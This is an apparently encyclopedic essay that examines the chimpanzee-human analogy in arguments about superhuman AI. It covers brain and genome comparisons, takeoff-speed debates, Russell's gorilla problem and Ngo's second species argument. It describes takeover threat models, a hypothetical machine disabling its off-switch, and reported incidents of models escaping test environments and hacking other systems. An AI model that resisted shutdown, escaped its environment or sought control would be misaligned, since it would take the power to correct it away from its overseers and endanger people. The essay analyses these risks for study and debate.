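# The chimpanzee-human gap as an argument about superhuman AI

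## The argument and the facts it starts from

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the chimpanzee-human argument, an analogy, to judge what machines more intelligent than people might do. Chimpanzees and humans descend from a common ancestor that lived roughly six million years ago, and they still resemble each other closely in body, brain and genes. But humans live on every continent, have walked on the moon, and keep chimpanzees in zoos. Wild chimpanzees live in parts of equatorial Africa, and their survival there depends mostly on how people use the land. Some writers infer that a modest gain in intelligence can bring enormous power, and that an AI somewhat more intelligent than people could gain the kind of power over them that they now have over chimpanzees.

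Intelligence, in this debate, means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many situations. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether it is one ability or several. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) recounts that Charles Spearman argued in 1904 for a general factor behind people's scores on many kinds of tests, while Louis Thurstone in 1938 named seven separate abilities, including verbal fluency and perceptual speed. Later theorists arranged the general and specific abilities in a hierarchy. But all of these psychologists wanted to explain why one person scores higher than another, and placing a chimpanzee, a person and a computer program on the same scale is a further step.

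Power is the ability to change one's surroundings and decide what happens to others. Species dominance is power on a larger scale, meaning one species' control over the living space, resources and survival of others. Different measures of dominance can give different results. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, while a slow one lasts years.

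### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The brains and genes of chimpanzees and humans differ only modestly.
2. Humans hold vastly more power than chimpanzees.
3. The difference in intelligence between the two species explains the difference in power.
4. AI can gain a lead in intelligence over humans comparable to the lead that humans have over chimpanzees.
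5. So AI could dominate humans.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. The argument depends most on premise 3, and its own defenders saw the difficulties with that premise. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), an AI theorist who did much to spread the argument, observes that humans seem to get more than four times the real-world return on their intelligence that chimpanzees get, from roughly four times the cortical volume and six times the prefrontal cortex. He also observes that people have produced all the technology in known history with essentially the same brain. An engineer today can do far more to change the world than a farmer could ten thousand years ago, though their brains are nearly the same.

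Anyone who holds premise 3 has to allow for both observations. The outline in *New report*, the post that announced the paper, includes the question of how to divide credit for the human-chimpanzee gap between individual humans being smarter and a one-time gain in the transition to humanity. Pothos and Widdows link human achievement to "communities of knowledge", a phrase they borrow for the way each person relies on what countless others know. The division of credit matters for premise 4 because, if much of human power came from something other than individual intelligence, a machine might become more intelligent than humans and still lack the corresponding power.

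### How much the two species differ

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes*, published a year earlier, gives about 7 million. Both lines have kept evolving since the split, and the argument uses the living chimpanzee as a stand-in for their common ancestor, which was not a chimpanzee and which nobody has seen.

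The stand-in is fair for brain size. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) reviews the fossil skulls and gives a capacity of 413 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus afarensis*, an early species on or near the human line, 600 to 640 for *Homo habilis*, 900 to 1,041 for *Homo erectus* and 1,350 for people today. The gap between the two living species looks like a single leap partly because all the species in between are extinct.

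An adult human brain weighs about 1,400 grams and a chimpanzee's about 390, a ratio of 3.6. The ratio is smaller, and much less certain, for neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which reasoning and language chiefly depend. Pittella cites 7.4 billion for the chimpanzee, from a study of one female, and four human averages that range from 10.2 to 21 billion depending on the study and the counting method, so a human has between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many. The review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* estimates that humans have about twice as many as other great apes, or some 8 billion more, with the same cortical layers and the same types of cell in the same proportions. By this account, the human cortex has more areas, but they are organized in the same way as those of earlier apes.

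Individuals vary a good deal around these averages. In the study with the lowest human average, the counts ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, so at least one person had slightly fewer cortical neurons than the chimpanzee. The chimpanzee count comes from one animal, which is weak evidence for any comparison. But if both counts are right, the number of cortical neurons alone cannot be what separates a person from a chimpanzee. Brain mass alone cannot explain the difference either. The African elephant's brain is far heavier than a human's, yet *The elephant brain in numbers* reports 5.6 billion neurons in its cortex, compared with an estimated 8 billion in the chimpanzee's.

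Some of the difference is in how the brain is wired, which is harder to express as a single number. Pittella describes the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres connecting the regions for producing and understanding speech, as well developed in humans and much reduced in chimpanzees.

Whether these differences count as "modest" depends on the comparison. A brain three or four times as large is a big difference between two mammals of roughly similar weight but a small one between two generations of computers, and the comparison with computers gives premise 1 its force in debates about AI. Yudkowsky cites doubling times of one to three years for various measures of computing, so a fourfold increase would take two to six years. He also warns that the obvious inference from brain size to hardware is "oversimplified", and the outline in *New report* attributes most of the difference between *Australopithecus*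 and modern humans to better "software", meaning how the brain works rather than its size.

The share of DNA that differs between humans and chimpanzees depends on what one counts. The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology against creationists, gives an example in its article *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025). The chimpanzee version of a 60-letter stretch of human DNA has one letter changed and a block of nine missing. It is correct to count this as two mutations, a difference of 3.3 percent, or as ten letters, a difference of 16.7 percent.

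The familiar 1 to 2 percent difference comes from lining up the corresponding stretches of the human and chimpanzee genomes and counting the single letters that differ. Biologists had reached similar figures by cruder methods long before anyone had sequenced the chimpanzee genome. The first full comparison, which the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) announced in *New Genome Comparison Finds Chimps, Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005), confirmed them. It found that the directly comparable DNA was almost 99 percent identical, or 96 percent identical with insertions and deletions included. Scientific American's *Relative Distance* divides the difference into 1.2 percent for single letters and another 2.7 percent for duplications and rearrangements.

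Even the narrow count rose with better genomes. A later alignment in *MUMmer4*, a paper on software for comparing genomes, covered 16 percent more sequence and gave a difference of 1.93 percent. The paper attributes the rise partly to the extra sequence and partly to a different method of counting.

Older techniques could not read the most repetitive parts of the genome, so these comparisons left them out. Yoo and colleagues assembled nearly complete genomes for six ape species and found that 12.5 to 27.3 percent of an ape genome either does not align with another ape's or does not match it one-to-one. For humans and chimpanzees, The Panda's Thumb gives a figure of 13.3 to 14.9 percent based on their data, and Why Evolution Is True's *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025) gives about 15 percent.

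The higher figure does little to weaken premise 1. The Panda's Thumb points out that, counted the same way, two chimpanzees differ by 8.8 percent and two gorillas by up to 13.8 percent, and nobody concludes that two gorillas differ mentally nearly as much as a person and a chimpanzee do. Yoo and colleagues also attribute part of the unaligned share to the limits of alignment methods in repetitive regions.

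Neither the 1 percent nor the 15 percent figure measures how far the two minds differ, so the lower figure is weaker support than people often suppose. NHGRI reported that most of the differences lie in DNA of little or no function, while as many as 3 million may fall in genes or other working parts of the genome. In Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?*, the geneticist David Haussler explains that a small change in DNA can greatly alter how the body uses a gene, which can produce still larger changes in traits. The typical human protein has acquired only one change since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, and the genetic evidence supports the narrower claim that evolution made humans largely by changing when and where the body uses parts that chimpanzees also have.

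### Level, speed and range

People draw three separate conclusions from the comparison, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

Step 5, the conclusion about level, is that an AI with a large enough lead in intelligence would hold power over people. It rests on premises 2, 3 and 4, which state that humans have vast power, that they have it because of their intelligence, and that AI could gain a similar lead. It does not need premise 1, that the biological difference between humans and chimpanzees is modest. If the two species' brains differed enormously, humans would still dominate chimpanzees, and an AI with an equally enormous lead could dominate humans. The modest difference bears only on how hard the lead is to obtain, since engineers may not need a vast improvement if evolution did not. The conclusion also does not depend on whether the AI takes a week or thirty years to gain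 its lead.

The conclusion about speed, that AI would gain its lead abruptly, rests mainly on premise 1. A small change to the brain, over a short stretch of evolutionary time, produced a huge gain in what the species could do, so a small change to an AI might do the same. The post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* identifies this as the usual evidence for abrupt progress, and its author complains that "slow", "fast" and "discontinuous" can mean entirely different things to different writers. It is easy to confuse how long a takeoff lasts with whether ability jumps between one system and the next. A takeoff made up of many small steps can still be over within months.

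Using human evolution to predict the pace of AI progress also requires assuming that AI development responds to effort roughly as evolution did. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts this. Evolution favours whatever leaves more offspring, and for most of its history that was seldom greater intelligence; when the pressure shifted, intelligence rose quickly. AI developers aim at capable systems from the beginning, so he thinks their progress should be smoother. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* replies that developers also aim at stand-ins for intelligence, such as skill at particular games or tasks, and that evolution ran into a steep rise even though it can move only in small steps. This is some reason to think that steep rises exist, but the author considers it a weak one, and settling most of the question would still require knowing how intelligence works.

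The conclusion about range is that if the span of ability from the least to the most able people is short compared with the distance from chimpanzee to human, an improving AI would cross it quickly, and might go from seeming dim to outdoing everyone with little warning. Yudkowsky pictures this as a line on which the village idiot and Einstein are very close together. This conclusion does not concern power, so it does not need premises 2 and 3. It does need an extension of premise 1, that people differ from one another far less than they differ from chimpanzees. It also assumes that there is a single scale of intelligence and that AI will move up it without stalling in the human range.

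NHGRI's genetic figures fit the extension, with about ten times as many differences between a human and a chimpanzee as between two humans. But they are awkward to rely on. If a modest biological difference gave humans their enormous advantage over chimpanzees, then small biological differences can have large effects, and the small genetic differences among people don't by themselves show that differences in ability are small.

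Five views of the comparison differ over these premises. People who think a slightly better brain brought vast power accept them all, and Yudkowsky, the best known of them, draws all three conclusions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans can keep control in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are, which he calls the gorilla problem. His question depends only on the conclusion about level. A third group thinks culture and cooperation made humans powerful, and rejects premise 3 as it stands. They credit the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and improves, and the ability and motive to pursue goals together. A fourth group holds that the step from chimpanzee to human happens only once, because a species either begins to accumulate culture or does not, so AI cannot gain the same kind of lead over people, who have already taken that step.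 A fifth group denies that people with AI tools are in anything like the chimpanzees' position, since people build the machines and can use them to extend their own abilities, as chimpanzees never could with humans.

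## The view that a slightly better brain brought vast power

By 2006, Yudkowsky was using a drawing to illustrate the chimpanzee-human argument in his lectures on the intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good had put forward that idea in 1965, suggesting that a machine able to design a better machine might repeat the step until it far surpassed human intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted to show his audience how much room there might be above the human level. He described the drawing in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008).

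### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky writes that people usually picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot up to Einstein because they deal only with other people. On his own line, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left-hand end, and the line continues far to the right with no one on it. He calls the distance from the idiot to Einstein "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments to the same design. He thinks a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either of theirs, and that a chimpanzee could not tell which of the two was the genius.

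Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to having grown up on science fiction, which led him to put a planet-sized computer at the right-hand end of the scale. He admits that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy. Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, had noticed that some academics seem to space the same figures evenly, with a college professor and a "transhuman" on the way to Einstein.

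The essay gives no reasons for Hofstadter's view, but he and Yudkowsky may have had different measurements in mind. Yudkowsky's line shows how much one would have to change the design of one brain to get another. A line showing what each mind can work out could look quite different. Einstein produced the general theory of relativity, which most people cannot follow even with a teacher, so Hofstadter has a good case on that line. The two lines would match only if equal changes in design brought equal changes in achievement, but the chimpanzee-human argument is that a small change in design brought a large gain in achievement. Measurements of how quickly AI has crossed the range of human ability are better evidence than anatomy of how far apart people's abilities are.

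The anatomical argument is also weak because mice have a hippocampus and a cerebellum too, so a list of shared parts would place a mouse close to Einstein as well. Deciding how far apart to place them requires a measure of how much brain designs differ, which the essay doesn't offer. Counts of genetic differences are the nearest thing to such a measure, and they do place any two people much closer to each other than to a chimpanzee.

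Yudkowsky defends the long empty stretch on the right on the grounds that the human brain is badly suited to the work people now give it. He writes that it evolved for chasing deer across the savanna and then arguing over who deserved more of the meat. A person must concentrate fully, with trillions of synapses firing, to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He finds it remarkable that Einstein could do physics with such an organ. He repeats the point in the 2013 paper, but concedes in a footnote that it is an impression from long familiarity with psychology and that no single study establishes it. Still, the claim that some room exists above the human level is modest, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped at the best possible design as soon as it produced a species able to ask whether a better one was possible.

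### What hominid evolution says about returns to intelligence

The 2013 paper tries to replace the drawing with something that evidence could contradict. Its central question is how much more ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. While each neutron led on average to fewer than one new neutron, the reaction levelled off each time the team pulled the control rod out a little further. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction sustained itself and doubled every two minutes. A self-improving AI might likewise level off or keep accelerating, depending on whether each improvement leads to slightly less or slightly more than one further improvement of the same size.

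Yudkowsky turns to the hominids, the human line since its split from the chimpanzee's, because their evolution is the best available record of a process that kept raising intelligence over a long period. He credits most of the gain in intelligence to better "software" rather than bigger brains, because evolution can change an organ's size quickly under strong pressure. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus* had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time.

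Some people argue that each further gain in intelligence requires exponentially more computing hardware, so progress must soon stall. He cites brain size as evidence against this, at least over the range that the hominids covered, because the human line got from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* without a brain a hundred times as large.

His more original inference concerns energy. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which leaves less for the immune system and the muscles. If an extra unit of energy produced more surviving offspring in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour individuals whose bodies shifted it there. Over time, a species should therefore reach a rough balance in which an extra unit adds about the same number of surviving offspring wherever the body uses it. Now suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring so that it does the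 same thinking on 19 percent. If more thinking would bring little further benefit, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere, much as a household with enough light would switch to efficient bulbs and have a smaller bill.

Hominid brains grew, and Yudkowsky concludes from this that better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. It follows that the human line had not yet reached the point where more thinking brought almost no further benefit, and that better wiring and larger brains may have reinforced each other.

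The inference is sound but limited, because it measures benefit in offspring. A larger brain leads to more offspring only if it improves thinking and better thinking helps its owner to reproduce. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Yudkowsky uses as his example of extreme intelligence, had one child. A small mental advantage might also have brought a disproportionately large reproductive one, for instance if everyone competed to mate with whoever seemed slightly cleverer. Yudkowsky grants that, to the extent this happened, the hominid record overstates what an AI would gain by thinking better about a scientific problem. He also grants that the record gives almost no figure for the size of the returns. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, and some people have brains 25 percent larger than average without being superintelligent.

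Yudkowsky also argues from the pace of human evolution. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He acknowledges that these are only named points in the fossil record, and that nobody has shown the two steps to contain equal gains in intelligence, but answers that brain size, signs of speech and preserved tools all appear to have advanced at a steady or slightly increasing rate. He adds that if progress had become steeply harder, other species should have caught up. Chimpanzees would have had time to evolve a simple language of words without grammar while the human line was developing syntax. By comparison, evolution has produced many poisonous species, and none is far ahead of the rest. But the human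 line did have near rivals, such as the Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than those of people today. They died out, so today's wide gap is not good evidence that nobody else came close.

A more serious complication is that selection for intelligence probably intensified over time. As hominids did more with their brains, competition among them depended more on brains, so a short period could contain a great deal of selection. Yudkowsky replies with a standard result from population genetics. If a new mutation raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*, its chance of eventually spreading through the whole population is about 2*s*, and in a population of size *N* the spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so.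 With a 0.3 percent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, most of the later ones would have disappeared before they could spread, and the brain would have stopped improving.

This reply rules out steeply falling returns for each mutation, but it allows for a large number of mutations, all under strong selection. Yudkowsky accepts that there may therefore be a very large gap in thinking ability between humans and chimpanzees, produced by a large amount of selection "rather than small amounts of optimization yielding huge returns". If so, the argument about level still holds, because humans would still owe their power to their minds. But the claim that a *slight* improvement was enough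 becomes much weaker, and the conclusion about speed relies on that claim.

Yudkowsky extends the argument from hominids to AI by assuming that engineers will not find any stage harder than evolution did. Engineers can look ahead, hold an entire design in mind and abandon a bad one, while evolution can only keep small changes that help immediately, which is why it has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel. Evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*, so he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then needed ninety more to reach the human level. A hominid's intelligence did nothing to speed up the redesign of its own brain, but an AI that could do AI research would speed up its own redesign as it improved. He therefore infers an abrupt future takeoff from steady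 past returns. He calls the minimum conditions for starting this self-improvement a "great open uncertainty".

### Bostrom, and Yudkowsky with Soares

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the argument to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He redrew the scale of intelligence with the village idiot and Einstein side by side, and concluded that building a machine as capable as the village idiot will almost certainly be harder than improving that machine until it surpasses everyone. But he attributes much of human power to accumulation. He writes that a modest advantage in general intelligence led people to language, technology and complex societies, and that the advantage compounded as each generation built on the work of earlier ones.

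Bostrom also separates the effort that goes into improving a system's intelligence, which he calls optimization power, from the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. The comparison with chimpanzees tends to merge the two. In his formula, the rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so a sudden gain can come from a surge of effort or from a stretch where improvement is easy. The hominid record shows a fast gain but doesn't clearly show which of these produced it.

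*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases the argument on generality. They treat intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it toward chosen outcomes, and they hold that people are special because they can do this in almost any domain, including ones their ancestors never encountered. Yudkowsky had already made this argument in a long online debate with Christiano, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarized in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Natural selection favored people who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the same brain was later able to master the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed to build a nuclear plant.

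Generality is a better basis for the argument than brain size because it explains why a gain that was useful on the savanna could matter so much more later. The argument still needs to explain why people with essentially the same brain as ours went so long without most of our technology. Yudkowsky answers that they had not yet developed inventions such as writing and science, which required no new brain and could therefore arrive very quickly by the standards of evolution.

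### The compute example

A simpler version of the argument uses brain size to forecast AI progress. A human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If the training compute of leading AI systems, meaning the total number of calculations used to train one, grows fivefold a year, it triples in ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. The argument goes that if tripling brain size took primates from living in forests to landing on the moon, then eight months of ordinary growth in compute might do something similar for AI.

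Training compute grows by the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size in under a year, even with different estimates of that ratio. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that training compute for leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At the lower rate, it triples in nine and a half months. Growing by the measured ratio of brain weights, 3.6, takes between nine and a half and eleven months. Pittella's range for cortical neurons, 1.4 to 2.8 times as many in humans, gives two and a half to eight months at the fivefold rate. The doubling times in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper give a longer period, two to six years, because they describe improvements in computing hardware, while AI companies have also bought many more chips and run them for longer.

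It is much less clear that brain size corresponds to training compute. A brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, are more like a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If brain size stands for the number of parameters, a tripling takes longer, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. A developer who triples both needs nine times the compute, which takes about sixteen months if compute grows fivefold a year.

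Brain size could also stand for running compute, the calculations a system performs while in use, since a larger brain does more work every second. A company could increase this almost immediately by renting three times as many chips. Yudkowsky finds this possibility more worrying because an AI could make large gains on existing computers. But three times the running compute may only provide three copies of the same system, or one copy that thinks for three times as long, and three chimpanzees together do not have a human's abilities.

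Training compute corresponds best to a brain's total activity over the years in which it learns. Humans take longer to grow up than chimpanzees, so by this measure the gap between the species is more than threefold, and eight months is too short.

Whichever match one chooses, the example assumes that size made the difference, which Yudkowsky himself rejects. He writes in the 2013 paper that attempts to predict the arrival of AI from the growth of computing power alone "appear entirely pointless to me", because the value of more hardware changes whenever someone improves the design. Elephants have larger brains than humans, which also suggests that size is not the same as ability.

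The example also assumes that a tripling has the same effect wherever it happens. Alexander reports that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from the rhesus monkey to the chimpanzee and again from the chimpanzee to the human. The second figure is higher than the cortical counts support, but the comparison doesn't depend on exact numbers. Only one of the two increases led to a species that could conquer the world. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, released in 2019, which is an increase of more than four triplings. GPT-3 was a large improvement, but nothing like the change from chimpanzee to human.

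Yudkowsky's side can accept both cases. On this view, most increases bring ordinary progress, but one crosses a threshold that nobody can identify in advance. This is coherent, but it makes the eight months much less informative. We could use them to estimate how often AI might pass a possible threshold, but not whether one lies ahead.

Alexander also tries scaling evolutionary time to the history of AI research. If evolutionary history began about 500 million years ago, with the Cambrian explosion of animal life, and AI research began in the mid-1950s, then the seven million years that separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees correspond to about one year of AI research. He calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced". That seems right, since nothing suggests that the two processes run at proportional speeds.

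### What evolution was selecting for

In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano doubts that evolution is a good guide to the pace of AI. He argues that chimpanzees were never under much pressure to get better at technology, science or culture, so simple changes that would have helped a great deal could go unused for millions of years. Individuals also gain little by passing on what they know, even when their group gains a lot. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find such changes early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years, finally opens a sales department, and sells millions overnight.

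In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo replies that developers overlook things too. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave most of a system's details to an automatic training process that they understand poorly. Ngo gives a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement, though he calls his numbers very rough. He also doubts that neglect fully explains the chimpanzee case, since culture may be of little use to a species that cannot yet copy skills accurately.

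In the discussion under Ngo's post, a commenter named Rohin answers that the comparison depends on what a process selects for, and that even if people were as clumsy as evolution, progress would still be gradual if they kept judging systems by usefulness. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) adds that the mechanisms also differ, since almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies.

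Rohin's point seems right for abilities that developers can measure, and Ngo's seems right for abilities that emerge unplanned. Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff, and Christiano, according to Alexander, still put the chance of that at about one in three.

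## The gorilla problem and the fate of the great apes

Christiano and Ngo disagreed about how quickly AI might pull ahead of people. Stuart Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote a leading AI textbook, uses the analogy to ask what would happen to people afterwards, regardless of the pace. He called this question the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019).

### Russell's question

Russell starts by claiming that people control their surroundings and other species because they are intelligent, which is premise 3 of the chimpanzee-human argument. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally began the lineage that led to humans. He writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", and supposes they would think very badly of this if they could discuss it. Russell's gorilla problem is whether humans can keep "their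 supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines.

Like the conclusion about level, this relies on premises 2, 3 and 4, not on a small biological gap. Gorillas are more distantly related to humans than chimpanzees are, and Russell also counts whales and dolphins among the species that survive only because people let them. Campanella (2024), retelling the problem for Project Syndicate, adds that gorillas and humans share almost 98 percent of their genes, but Russell's question doesn't depend on that figure.

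The gorilla problem does not require a single scale of intelligence. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees. The reply works because the problem depends on whichever abilities give one species control over another, not on overall intelligence. But Russell then needs to explain which abilities those are, since a machine could far exceed people in many others without threatening them.

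The worry is older than AI. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country destroys its machines after one party warns that people will come to rank as far below machines as "the beasts of the field" rank below people. Alan Turing cited the novel in a 1951 lecture, saying that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

Russell thinks this fear is too vague to act on. If it were all we had, the only plausible response would be to ban human-level, general-purpose AI. He doubts a ban would work, because such AI would be worth thousands of trillions of dollars and much of the progress towards it happens on whiteboards around the world, where nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid. The whiteboard argument has weakened since 2019, because leading systems now need vast numbers of chips, which are easier to monitor than equations.

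Russell finds a better explanation of the danger in the legend of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. But people can't write down everything they care about, and a sufficiently capable machine may achieve its objective at the expense of whatever they left out. In one example, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it induces tumours in everyone alive so that it can test millions of compounds at once.

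People may not be able to turn off a sufficiently intelligent machine. If its task is to fetch coffee, it will fail if someone switches it off first, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Money and computing power would be useful to it for similar reasons. Russell writes that the machine prevails when its goals conflict with a person's.

Russell uses the gorillas to pose a question, and he answers that the danger lies in machines with the wrong objectives. He proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but remain uncertain what those preferences are.

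### The second species argument

Ngo turned the question into an argument with a conclusion in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of mental tasks as people can. Ngo reasons that people control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually become better than people at the tasks through which people keep that control. If those AIs do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He breaks this into four claims:

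1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo argues only that there is a significant chance of all this without a concerted effort to prevent it. Claim 1 is close to premise 4 of the chimpanzee-human argument, and claim 4 strengthens that argument's conclusion from "could" to "will". Claims 2 and 3 are new, and they are needed because a system can have the ability to take control without ever trying to.

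He is most confident in claim 1, followed by claims 4, 3 and 2, assuming in each case that the earlier claims are true. He gives no figures, but if each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 41 percent. A person can therefore find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

The comparison with apes does little to support claim 2. Ngo writes that human success came from a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as from intelligence. Evolution gave people that drive, but AI developers may not give it to their systems, and Ngo concedes that his claims about AI goals may rely too much on human psychology. Russell's example of a coffee machine that protects itself without any such drive is a partial reply. But the machine does so only because it pursues a definite objective single-mindedly, and claim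 2 is about whether AIs will behave like that.

Ngo also says that claim 4 depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well people cooperate. Speed matters here because a slow takeoff would give people more chances to stop an AI from using its lead, though the conclusion about level does not depend on speed.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a story that makes an idea easy to grasp. This seems fair for the species comparison on its own. Ngo's version is more useful because critics can identify which of its four claims they reject.

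### Hinton's warnings

Geoffrey Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, has used several other animals in his analogies. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports on his appearances at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife, in October 2026. Hinton said that people think they are more intelligent than chickens and therefore don't consider chickens worthy of rights. He also compared AI to a tiger cub that may devour its owner when it grows up, and said that getting rid of the cub was not an option because AI offers too many benefits.

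The tiger is dangerous because of its strength rather than its intelligence, but it is closer to AI than the gorilla is in that its owner chose to bring it home and raise it.

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying that people will not be able to keep control of AIs by "just outthinking them". Hinton has put the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. At a conference in Toronto, he said that he "optimistically" believed it was below 15 percent (BetaKit, *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*). He also says that nobody has a clue what AI will be like in ten years, so these figures are best read as a measure of his concern. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who joined him on a panel in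 August, objected to "fear-mongering" and described AI as a powerful tool that can do harm in the wrong hands. If she is right, the danger is that people will misuse AI, and we do not need to worry about it as a second species.

### What happened to the apes

The great apes have long lived alongside a more powerful species, so their history is a partial test of the analogy. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List classes chimpanzees and bonobos as Endangered. It classes western gorillas as Critically Endangered, a worse category, because hunting and the Ebola virus have reduced their numbers so quickly.

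Apes are hard to count, so totals for a whole species are rough. Uganda's Bwindi Impenetrable National Park is famous for its gorillas, but nobody did a dedicated count of its chimpanzees until 2025. IBTimes Singapore's *Bwindi Impenetrable National Park Conducts Its First Ever Chimpanzee Census* (2026) explains that the surveyors divided the forest into zones, tracked new and old nests, and arrived at a total of 426 chimpanzees.

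The two subspecies of eastern gorilla have fared very differently. Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026), citing the German natural history society Senckenberg, reports that eastern lowland gorillas have declined by about 60 percent in 20 years, or about 4.5 percent a year, to fewer than 7,000. Senckenberg attributes the decline to poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict.

Mountain gorillas have recovered. The usual figure is 1,063, which Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) traces to a 2015 census in the Virunga Mountains and a 2018 census in Bwindi. allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) presents the same number as new. Estimates of the low point range from about 300 in 1990 (allAfrica) to 400 in the 1980s (The Independent's *Rare twins born to mountain gorilla family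 in Virunga National Park*, 2026) and just under 620 in the same decade (Deutschlandfunk). Depending on which is right, the population has since grown by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5. The IUCN moved mountain gorillas from Critically Endangered to Endangered in 2018, and a Ugandan official told Xinhua that early results from a newer census show further growth.

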